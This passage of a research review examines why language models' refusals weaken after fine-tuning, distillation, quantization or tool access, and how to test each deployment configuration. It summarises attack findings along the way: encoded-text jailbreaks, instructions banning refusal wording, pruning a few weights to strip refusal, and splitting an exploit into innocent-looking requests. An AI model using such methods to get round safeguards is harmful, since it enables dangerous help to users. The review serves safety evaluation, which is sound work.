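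If refusals depend on the opening of a reply, protecting the opening during further training should protect refusals. Qi and colleagues tested this by penalizing changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than later changes. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 88.9% of harmful requests without the penalty and 4.6% with it. When the training data consisted of harmless dialogue summaries, the penalty reduced harmful compliance from 23.4% to 3.2% and barely lowered the quality of the summaries. Training on harmless replies is close to distillation, so this is good evidence that changed openings cause much of the loss of refusals in distillation. Nobody has yet tried the penalty on a student model that learns from a teacher's probabilities.

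The explanation fits quantization less well. Kaya's 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B refused more jailbreak prompts only when it wrote its own opening, as the explanation predicts. But 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B became more compliant only when Kaya had supplied the opening, so quantization must have affected the text after the opening.

The evidence from tool use is also mixed. A tool call doesn't begin with the words that usually start a refusal, so a model trained mainly on those words might refuse less. However, Gemma 3 27B sometimes wrote a refusal and then made the harmful call in the same turn, although on this explanation starting with a refusal should have made that call unlikely.

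*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's activations also separate harmful from harmless text after the opening of a reply, and do so better as the reply goes on. The separation was clear only when the researchers inserted the control tokens that normally start the model's turn. This may help explain why distilled models sometimes lose more refusals when a program drops the chat template, but the study did not test distilled models.

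### A small set of weights

Refusal might instead be fragile because it depends on a small part of the network. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights that matter for refusal but not for other abilities. They scored every weight in Llama 2 7B Chat with the formula that *Q-resafe* also uses, once on refusals and once on ordinary answers. They then selected the weights that scored highly for refusals but not for ordinary answers.

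Setting fewer than 3% of the weights to zero raised compliance on 100 AdvBench requests from 0% to more than 90%. Average accuracy on six ability tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. Guessing would score about 38% overall, because three of the tests have only two options, so a fall to 50% would remove more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Another method, which removed a few components from each weight matrix, separated refusal from ability better, raising compliance to 71% while accuracy remained at 58%.

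In August 2026, Zong and colleagues tested which weights could restore refusal. They copied weights from RealSafe-R1-7B into the DeepSeek student it was made from. Each layer of these models has attention weights, which combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward (MLP) weights, which process each token separately. The test used 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, all chosen because RealSafe refused them and the student answered them.

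| Weights copied | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| Feed-forward, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| Feed-forward, layers 8–11 | 13 | 1 |
| Both kinds, first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Both kinds, second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |

The feed-forward weights restored more refusals than the attention weights, by a ratio of 61 to 8, but this model also has about seven times as many feed-forward weights as attention weights. The two ratios are almost the same, so the result does not show that a single feed-forward weight matters more than a single attention weight.

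The evidence that refusal depends on a particular part of the network is also mixed. In all six searches, which covered two pairs of models and three test sets, layers 8 to 11 were the best group of feed-forward layers to copy first. Yet in the second pair, copying only this group restored at most 2 of 30 refusals. The groups also affect one another, since copying six of the seven groups in the larger test restored 64 refusals and copying all seven restored 61. Refusal is spread unevenly through the network, but restoring most of it takes far more than 3% of the weights.

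If a few weights carry refusal, freezing them should protect it during further training. Wei and colleagues froze the 67% of weights most important for safety and trained the rest on Alpaca examples.

| Training examples | Harmful compliance, nothing frozen | Harmful compliance, 67% frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 23% |
| 50 | 91% | 85% |
| 100 | 94% | 89% |

Freezing helped with ten training examples but hardly at all with 50 or more. Training can apparently still make the model comply by changing the unfrozen weights. These rates are far above the 5.2% in the earlier Alpaca test of the same model, so the training settings probably differed. The comparison within each row is still fair.

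The idea does no better at predicting which quantized copies lose refusals. Kadadekar found extra rounding error in safety-associated neurons whether or not the copy failed. Kaya shuffled the errors within small groups of weights, and the shuffled errors had different effects from the real ones. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored layers with two importance measures used in pruning. The layers that scored highest were often not the ones where noise or quantization weakened safety most. The weights a model needs for refusal are therefore not necessarily the ones where rounding does the most damage.

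Nor can damage to a few important weights explain the effect of tools, which leave the weights alone.

### Gaps in safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes mismatched generalization as an explanation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand a request in a form in which it never learned to refuse. This explanation does not require damaged weights.

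To test it, they wrote 32 harmful requests and their replies in an unusual text encoding. GPT-4 complied with 34% of the encoded requests, compared with 3% in plain English. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3% either way, because it usually could not understand the encoded requests. GPT-4's greater ability had created a new way around its refusals. The set is small, but GPT-4's increase from 1 request to 11 is too large to attribute to chance.

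The best explanation for the effect of tools is that safety training doesn't fully carry over to tool calls. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had already listed JSON output among the formats that safety training might not cover, and tool calls usually use JSON. The models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested still recognized harm when they had tools, so the failure was mainly in the step from recognizing harm to refusing.

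Their prediction about ability fits the evidence less well. If more capable models have more gaps, larger models should lose more refusals when they get tools. Qwen3 32B did lose more than Qwen3 8B (67 points compared with 43), but Llama 3.1 70B lost much less than Llama 3.1 8B (29 points compared with 85).

*Jailbroken* proposes competing objectives as a second cause. Models learn both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and the two can conflict. Instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal raised GPT-4's compliance from 3% to 25%, while reversing those instructions lowered it to 0%. A similar conflict could explain why a model that could already see the tools refused even less when told to act. It could also explain some of the harm in scaffolds that tell a model to keep working until it finishes.

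Gaps in training data explain why a student that saw no harmful requests in training doesn't inherit refusals, but they don't explain why a student loses refusals it already had. Gemma 2 2B lost refusals even though Budathoki and colleagues trained and tested it in its normal chat template, where it had previously refused. The same explanation fails for quantization, which changes refusals even though the requests and their format stay the same.

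A chatbot might also add instructions or other context that safety training did not cover. But a hidden prompt could instead make the model more cautious, so this explanation does not predict whether the model will refuse more in a chatbot or through an API.

### A pull towards pretrained behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that further training pulls a model back towards what it learned in pretraining. They call this elasticity. Their theory considers a model that has learned from a large pretraining set and a small alignment set. When it trains on a little new data, its fit to each of the older sets changes in inverse proportion to the set's size:

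N_pretraining × Δ_pretraining ≈ N_alignment × Δ_alignment.

Here N is the amount of data, and Δ is the change in KL divergence between the model and that data. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times as large as the alignment set, the fit to the alignment data changes about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. Similarly, when two springs joined end to end are pulled, the weaker one stretches further. The proof assumes independent datasets with a particular statistical distribution, so for real models the formula gives at best a rough tendency.

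In one experiment, Ji and colleagues trained three pretrained models on alignment data and saved each at three stages. They then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones, and vice versa. Training loss was lower when later versions were trained on earlier versions' outputs in all 27 comparisons, though once by only 0.0002. The two directions used different texts, and the earlier versions' outputs may simply have been easier to predict, so the result does not prove that models tend to return to their earlier behaviour.

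In their second, more direct experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. Safety also initially dropped faster in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. This suggests that adding more of the same safety training may not make refusals last.

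The theory predicts that even harmless training data will weaken refusal, which matches the results of Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* and those of many of the distilled students. However, the amount of data is not all that matters. The control students that König and colleagues trained on 1,000 harmless replies from their own model family stayed almost as safe as their teacher. The distilled students that Kini and colleagues tested also refused far more ordinary moral questions than the chat models did. This does not look like a return to pretraining, because a pretrained model has little reason to refuse such questions.

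Elasticity does not cover tools, which involve no further training, and its formula does not cover quantization either. Extending the idea to any disturbance does not fit the evidence, because a pull back towards pretraining should have made Kaya's 4-bit Llama refuse less, and it refused more.

### Refusal as a threshold decision

The last explanation treats refusal as a threshold decision. A model refuses when

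h + e > t,

where h is the strength of its internal case for refusing, e is any disturbance and t is the threshold. The difference h − t is the margin, and Larsen's tests with different seeds and temperatures suggest that it is often small.

Noise experiments test this idea without adding data or changing the request. Shahani and colleagues (2025), cited by Liu and colleagues, found that noise in a model's activations weakened its safety. Liu and colleagues compared activation noise, random weight changes and quantization in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used two judge models to label the replies to HarmBench requests.

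| Disturbance | Perplexity | Harmful compliance, HarmBench judge | Harmful compliance, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% |
| Weak noise in weights | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Strong noise in weights | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% |
| Moderate noise in activations | 12.3 | 20.3% | 19.3% |
| Strongest noise in activations | 22.3 | 23.3% | 62.7% |

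Every disturbance raised harmful compliance, though the judges disagreed widely about the most damaged model. This seems to conflict with Kaya's finding that random noise moved models in both directions and had almost no effect on average. Different starting rates could explain the conflict, because reversing decisions at random barely changes a compliance rate already near 50%. The weak weight noise raised compliance by 4.0 points from 10.7%, which is what reversing about 5% of all decisions at random would do. Kaya's Llama already complied with 45% of the jailbreak prompts, so the same share of reversals would raise its compliance by only about half a point.

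Random reversals do not explain the real quantization shifts. In the table, 4-bit rounding harmed text prediction less than the weak noise did, but raised harmful compliance by more than twice as much. Liu and colleagues did not match the random noise to the rounding errors in size, but Kaya did, and the random errors still did not reproduce the shifts. The threshold explanation therefore needs the added claim that some rounding errors push many close decisions in the same direction.

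The pattern of rounding errors, and not only their size, can also affect abilities other than refusal. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) studied how rounding activations affects retrieval, the ability to find information in a text. Random noise of matched size reproduced only 59% of the damage in Llama 3.2 3B and 63% in Gemma 2 2B, even after a treatment that made the rounding errors more like noise. The pattern's effect on refusal therefore does not show that refusal is unusually fragile.

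The best evidence that margins matter comes from further safety training. Before it, rounding Llama 3 8B to 4 bits raised harmful compliance by 10.3 points on the HarmBench judge's labels. After 100 more steps of ordinary safety training, the same rounding raised it by only 2.3 points, from 6.7% to 9.0%. The training had probably made many refusals firmer, although Liu and colleagues did not measure the margins of individual decisions. They then added a few steps that adjusted the model to lower its estimated loss at slightly altered weights. With one version of this method, harmful compliance at 4 bits fell from 9.0% to 6.7%. That is a difference of about seven requests, so it could be chance.

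The threshold explanation also allows refusal to fail while the refusal direction stays intact, since h can fall or t can rise. But nobody has a reliable measure of the whole margin. Kaya's weak results for position along the direction suggest that this position captures only part of h.

### Can one cause cover all four changes?

A single cause probably cannot explain all four cases. Damage to the weights cannot be the general cause, because giving a model tools lowers refusal without changing its weights. Gaps in the situations covered by safety training cannot be either, because quantization can change refusal even when the request, template and instructions stay the same. A general explanation would also need to account for models that refuse more after a change, and most theories of fragile refusal predict only less refusal.

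The threshold idea comes closest because it can describe every case. Rounding disturbs h, distillation can change both h and t, tools seem to raise t, and a chatbot's hidden prompt could move t in either direction. But because the idea allows any term to move in any direction, it predicts little by itself. It describes a weakness that the four changes may share without explaining why each shift happens. The shift with tools probably comes from missing or conflicting training, and the shift in students probably comes from training that changes how replies begin.

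An experiment could separate the three strongest explanations. Researchers would start with one open model whose refusals weaken under 4-bit rounding, distillation on harmless instructions, and tools. They would then make three versions of it, each with the same amount of extra safety training:

- One version learns from recovery examples, in which a harmful reply turns into a refusal.
- Another learns to decline harmful tasks when it has tools.
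- The third gets more ordinary chat refusals until it refuses by clearly wider margins.

All three versions would need similar over-refusal rates before the test, so that none could do well by refusing everything. The researchers would then quantize each version, distil it on the same harmless instructions and give it the same tools. For each explanation, the table shows which version should keep its refusals best if that explanation were enough on its own.

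| Explanation | 4-bit rounding | Distillation | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal lies in the first few tokens | Recovery examples | Recovery examples | Recovery examples |
| Safety training has gaps | No clear winner | No clear winner | Refusals with tools |
| Weakly held refusals flip | Wider margins | Wider margins | Wider margins |

The evidence is mixed. More safety training reduced the harm from quantization in Llama 3 8B, and Qi and colleagues found that a model with recovery training lost fewer refusals when it was later trained on harmless data. For tool use, training on refusals in that setting seems the most direct remedy. But three models made fewer harmful tool calls after Nawal and colleagues trained them on plain chat refusals, which suggests that such training sometimes carries over.

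## What would it take to test each surface?

To detect a shift of 5 percentage points on one surface, a tester typically needs about 560 harmful requests, a similar number of benign ones, and a reference version of the model that answers the same requests. Most teams could do this for one surface. Testing every combination of precision, scaffold, interface and system prompt takes far more work, so testers have to choose which ones to test. AI companies publish results for some of their own surfaces, but it is much less clear who is responsible for testing other people's copies and products.

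### A procedure for one surface

Suppose a company wants to use a 4-bit copy of an open model as an agent that pays invoices. It could test the agent as follows:

1. List the surfaces that people will use. For each one, record the exact weights file, chat template, system prompt, tools, scaffold version and interface. "4-bit" is not a sufficient description.
2. Fix a reference version. Comparing the agent with the full-precision model in the same scaffold shows the effect of rounding. Comparing it with the full-precision model in plain chat shows how far the agent has moved from what the developer tested.
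3. Send the same requests to both versions, and give each harmful task a harmless twin. An agent that refuses to pay any invoice would otherwise look perfectly safe.
4. Score actions as well as words. The log of tool calls shows whether a payment went out, whatever the agent wrote. Count blocks by filters and broken replies separately from refusals.
5. Decide how large a difference is acceptable before seeing any results.
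6. Include a change that should have no effect, such as an 8-bit copy. If it appears to shift refusals as much as the 4-bit copy does, the test cannot show that 4-bit rounding caused the shift.

The company should also check that the scaffold is working during the test. Gringras found that a benchmark's own safety instructions can take up the only place available for the scaffold's instructions. In one framework, this stopped the scaffold from working in all ten cases examined with GPT-5.2. A tester who missed this would have mistaken the behaviour of a nearly bare model for that of an agent.

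### How much difference is acceptable?

Kaya chose a margin of 5 points in either direction and wrote down the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them. Two versions counted as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for the shift lay inside the margin.

A copy passes this test only if the results rule out a large shift. For 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B with a supplied opening, the judge's labels gave an interval of −3.0 to +3.0 points, so the copy passed. The human labels, which covered only a sample of the replies, gave −9.1 to +10.7. That interval also shows no significant shift, but it is too wide to rule out a large one, so a tester with such a result needs more labels.

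A fixed margin can be too generous when harmful replies are rare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model avoided giving harmful help 99.53% of the time in the claude.ai chatbot and 94.67% of the time through the API without a system prompt. The 4.86-point difference is less than Kaya's margin, but harmful replies were about 11 times as common through the API (5.33% compared with 0.47%). For a model that rarely complies, a tester needs a smaller margin or a limit on the ratio between the two rates of harmful replies. The limit should also depend on how serious the harm is, since one extra fraudulent payment matters more than one extra rude joke.

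Gringras suggests reporting the number needed to harm, a measure from medicine that is easier to picture than a percentage. It is one divided by the increase in the rate of unsafe answers. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points, so it produced about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions (1/0.073). The number needs to be calculated separately for each model and type of request, since averages can hide large differences.

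### How many requests does a test need?

The sample size depends on the churn and on the shift the tester wants to detect. Each request scores +1 if only the new version complies, −1 if only the reference complies, and 0 if both do the same. The average score is the shift, d. If c is the churn, the variance of the scores is c − d², which equals c when there is no real shift.

Testers often accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. The corresponding values from the normal curve are 1.96 and 0.84, so the shift must satisfy

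d = 1.96 × √(c/n) + 0.84 × √((c − d²)/n).

Solving for the number of requests gives

n = (1.96 × √c + 0.84 × √(c − d²))² / d².

The table shows the result for three levels of churn.

| Churn | To detect 10 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 77 | 312 | 1,958 |
| 18% | 139 | 563 | 3,526 |
| 30% | 233 | 939 | 5,878 |

Halving the shift to be detected roughly quadruples the number of requests needed. That number also depends on churn, which a tester can estimate from a small pilot. The middle row matches two of Kaya's 4-bit copies, which had churn of 18.0% and 18.5% with a supplied opening. The third copy had churn of 8.0%, so 249 requests would have been enough.

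Kaya used 562 requests, almost exactly the number that the formula gives for a 5-point shift. A first run of one experiment, on only 150 requests, was inconclusive. Kaya had added the 4-bit rounding error to the full-precision weights of Qwen2.5-3B, which should have reproduced the behaviour of the real 4-bit copy. Harmful compliance rose by 0.7 points in this reconstruction and by 4.7 points in the real copy. This suggested that the reconstruction might have failed, but the interval for the difference ran from −9.3 to +1.3 points. On all 562 requests, the rises were 4.8 and 6.2 points respectively.

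Showing that two versions are equivalent takes slightly more requests than detecting a shift of the same size. With 18% churn and no real shift, a tester needs about 617 requests for an 80% chance of passing Kaya's 5-point test.

Public benchmarks are too small to detect the smallest shifts. AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and the text part of HarmBench together contain 1,360 harmful requests, but detecting a 2-point shift at 18% churn takes 3,526. Adding new requests would help more than rewording existing ones, because a model tends to treat different wordings of one request alike. Small shifts are even harder to detect in agents, since AgentHarm has only 110 basic tasks, enough to reliably detect shifts of about 11 points or more at 18% churn.

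### From one surface to 72

A model available at four precisions, with three scaffolds, three interfaces and two system prompts, has 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 surfaces. Testing each surface on 563 harmful requests takes 40,536 runs. Adding the same number of benign requests brings the total to about 81,000.

Even this is too few if the tester wants to trust every result. If nothing had changed, comparing 71 surfaces with one reference would still produce three or four false alarms on average. A simple correction for 71 tests raises the requirement to about 1,280 harmful requests per surface, or 92,000 runs in total, before adding any benign requests.

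For small chat models, computing time isn't the main obstacle. Kadadekar generated 48,603 replies for the safety tests in about 35 GPU-hours. At that speed, 40,536 runs would take 29 GPU-hours and cost less than $25 at the $0.77 an hour Kadadekar paid to rent the larger of two GPUs. Testing agents costs much more, because one task can take dozens of model calls and the tester has to reset the files and accounts between runs.

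The amount of human checking also grows with the number of surfaces. Kaya reduced the work by reading every pair of replies to which the judge gave different labels, but only 25 random pairs from each of the two groups in which the labels matched. Checking three 4-bit copies still took 800 labels. At that rate, 71 comparisons would take about 19,000.

### Screening by the wording of refusals

One way to save work is to give every copy a short test and fully test only those that look suspicious. Kadadekar's score for changes in the wording of refusals, called the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI), can serve as the short test. It uses four features:

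- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
- the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals
- how evenly the refusals are spread across those openings
- the average length of a refusal.

Each change is scaled from 0 to 1 across all the copies in the study, then weighted by how strongly that feature was correlated with lost refusals:

RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄,

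where φ is the scaled size of a change and w is its weight. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk and a score of 0.40 or more as high risk. In the GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of refusals with the most common opening fell by 33.5 points and refusals grew by 68 tokens on average. The copy scored 0.43.

The index cleared 23 of the 45 copies. If the short test uses 100 requests and the full test 563 new ones, skipping the full test for those copies would save about a third of the runs. The index missed none of the ten dangerous copies, but Kadadekar had calibrated it on the same data. Recalculating the weights without each copy in turn gave the same result, but the features and cut-offs still came from the full set. Even if the ten dangerous copies were a random sample, the 95% interval for the index's detection rate starts at 72%, so it could miss more than a quarter of dangerous copies.

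Most of the benefit also comes from a single feature. The change in the number of different openings was enough to identify nine of the ten copies. The change in the refusal rate was enough to identify only eight, which is odd because Kadadekar had classed these copies as dangerous for their loss of refusals. The short test may have used fewer requests than the full one, or different ones.

Kadadekar advises recalibrating the index for models with more than 13 billion parameters, multi-turn conversations, languages other than English and a new family of judge model. Agents would probably need a new index, since an agent can refuse in its usual words and still make the harmful tool call. A company would therefore have to test many of its own surfaces in full before the screen could save it any work.

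### Choosing which combinations to test

A tester can cut the 72 surfaces to nine by starting from the reference and changing one thing at a time. Testing nine surfaces with 563 harmful requests takes 5,067 runs. This works if the effects on refusal add up, but two changes that are harmless separately can cause a failure together. Suppose a model refuses when an internal score exceeds a threshold, and the score starts at 5 and the threshold at 3. Quantization alone lowers the score to 4, and tools alone raise the threshold to 4.5, so the model still refuses in either case. With both changes, the score of 4 is below the threshold of 4.5, and the model complies.

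Effects do not always build up in this way, as Prasad and Pal found for quantization and temperature. Much less evidence exists about quantized models in agent scaffolds, so that combination is worth testing directly.

Software testers often use a compromise called pairwise testing, which chooses a small set of configurations so that every pair of settings appears at least once. Here, twelve surfaces are enough, and testing them would take 6,756 runs with harmful requests. A 4-bit copy would appear at least once with each scaffold, each interface and each system prompt. If one of the twelve failed, the tester would need more runs to identify which settings caused the failure.

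Some combinations need little testing. If two interfaces send the model identical text with the same settings and only display its reply differently, the model's own refusals should not differ, so the tester needs to check only the display and any filters.

It also makes sense to test the most widely used surfaces first, because a failure there affects the most users. But someone who wants harmful help can look for the surface that refuses least, so a 2-bit copy with few users may still be worth testing if anyone can download it.

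### Would a few standard surfaces be enough?

Developers could reasonably test every model on the same short list of surfaces, such as plain chat, one 4-bit format and one agent scaffold. Results would be comparable across models, and developers would be more likely to run a short test than a long one. Some changes also have small average effects. In Gringras's study, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety scores, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark.

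However, the scaffold's average effect is small partly because its effects differ between benchmarks. Those differences explained another 1.5% of the variation, three times as much as the scaffold alone. Most of the questions also contained nothing to refuse. Testing with a standard list of scaffolds that included Mini-SWE-agent but not Codex would have missed the sharp rise in harm that Feng and colleagues found in GLM-5.3.

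Kaya recommends quantizing to 8 bits where there is enough memory and testing each 4-bit copy against its original, because nothing measured in the study could predict which ones would shift. If the list of tested surfaces is fixed, developers may train their models to do well on those surfaces without improving the others.

A standard list therefore works well for comparing models but poorly for approving a particular product. A company that has settled on one surface can test it directly. Running 563 harmful and 563 benign requests on two versions takes 2,252 runs. Gringras proposes publishing the results as a scorecard, with a row for each configuration and a column for each kind of safety, so that users can look for the row closest to their own set-up.

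### What AI companies test now

Recent system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, cover more than one surface. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful and benign requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. It reports each result both for the API without a system prompt and for claude.ai with a nearly final version of its system prompt. The tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, such as real-time monitoring.

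The two configurations run the same model, and Anthropic credits the system prompt's safety instructions for claude.ai's better results. The improvement came with very little over-refusal, since the model refused 0.34% of the benign requests on claude.ai and none through the API. This difference between an API and a chatbot is clearer than the independent comparisons found, although some of it depends on strict grading. Many of the API replies that Anthropic counted as harmful refused the explicit request and discouraged drug use, but then gave practical details about making it less dangerous.

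The gap was also large in long conversations about child safety. The model behaved appropriately throughout 84% of them on the API and 100% on claude.ai. Anthropic advises API developers to add their own safety instructions, so the API result is a better guide than the claude.ai result for developers who add none, although production safeguards may stop some harmful replies.

Other parts of the card cover agents that write code, operate a computer or use a browser. Trajectory Labs, one of the outside groups that attacked Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, sent more than 6,500 requests and never got a complete working exploit from the model alone. In four sessions, the testers got one by splitting the work into innocent-looking requests and using a weaker model for the rest. Testing one model at a time would have missed this route.

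OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports tests of the model without the safeguards around it. These tests show how the model itself behaves, but not how often a harmful request succeeds in the finished product. The tests for users under 18 are an exception, because OpenAI ran them with that age group's protections on. The card's agent tests score the model's actions as well as its final reply, and one of them covers ChatGPT conversations with connected services.

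OpenAI built its main tests from difficult cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the scores do not estimate how often failures happen in ordinary use and are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. OpenAI also updates the card when it releases related products. In September 2026 it added an appendix on two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and another on dots, its always-on agents, which run on Astra.

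Companies can also sell the same weights under different names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable has strong protections on biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos. A refusal rate measured on one may not hold for the other.

### Official tests and other people's copies

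The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. Developers who follow that chapter evaluate serious risks with tools and scaffolds that match the model's expected use. This supports testing agents as well as chat models, but the code does not require a separate refusal rate for every surface. Under its compliance framework for both this code and California's frontier AI law, Anthropic gives outside evaluators different versions of a model, including versions not trained to refuse harmful requests.

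Government institutes also test some models. The system card for Anthropic's newest models has a section on testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That section is among the alignment tests, not under harmful requests, so the institute probably did not check refusals on each surface. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's open models in September 2025. The center tested them both as chat models facing a jailbreak and as agents facing hidden malicious instructions.

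Responsibility is clearest when a company tests and runs its own product. When another business builds on the API, the model's developer still controls the weights and can add filters, but the business chooses the system prompt, tools and scaffold, so only it can test the complete product before its customers use it.

Anyone can publish a compressed copy of an open model, and the original developer may never see it. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Quantization takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who publishes a 4-bit copy would not normally take on a model provider's duties, even if the copy refuses far less than the original.

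The publisher is still best placed to run the test, because one comparison could serve everyone who downloads the copy. If the publisher reports no results, each company that uses the copy has to run its own test or rely on figures for a different version.
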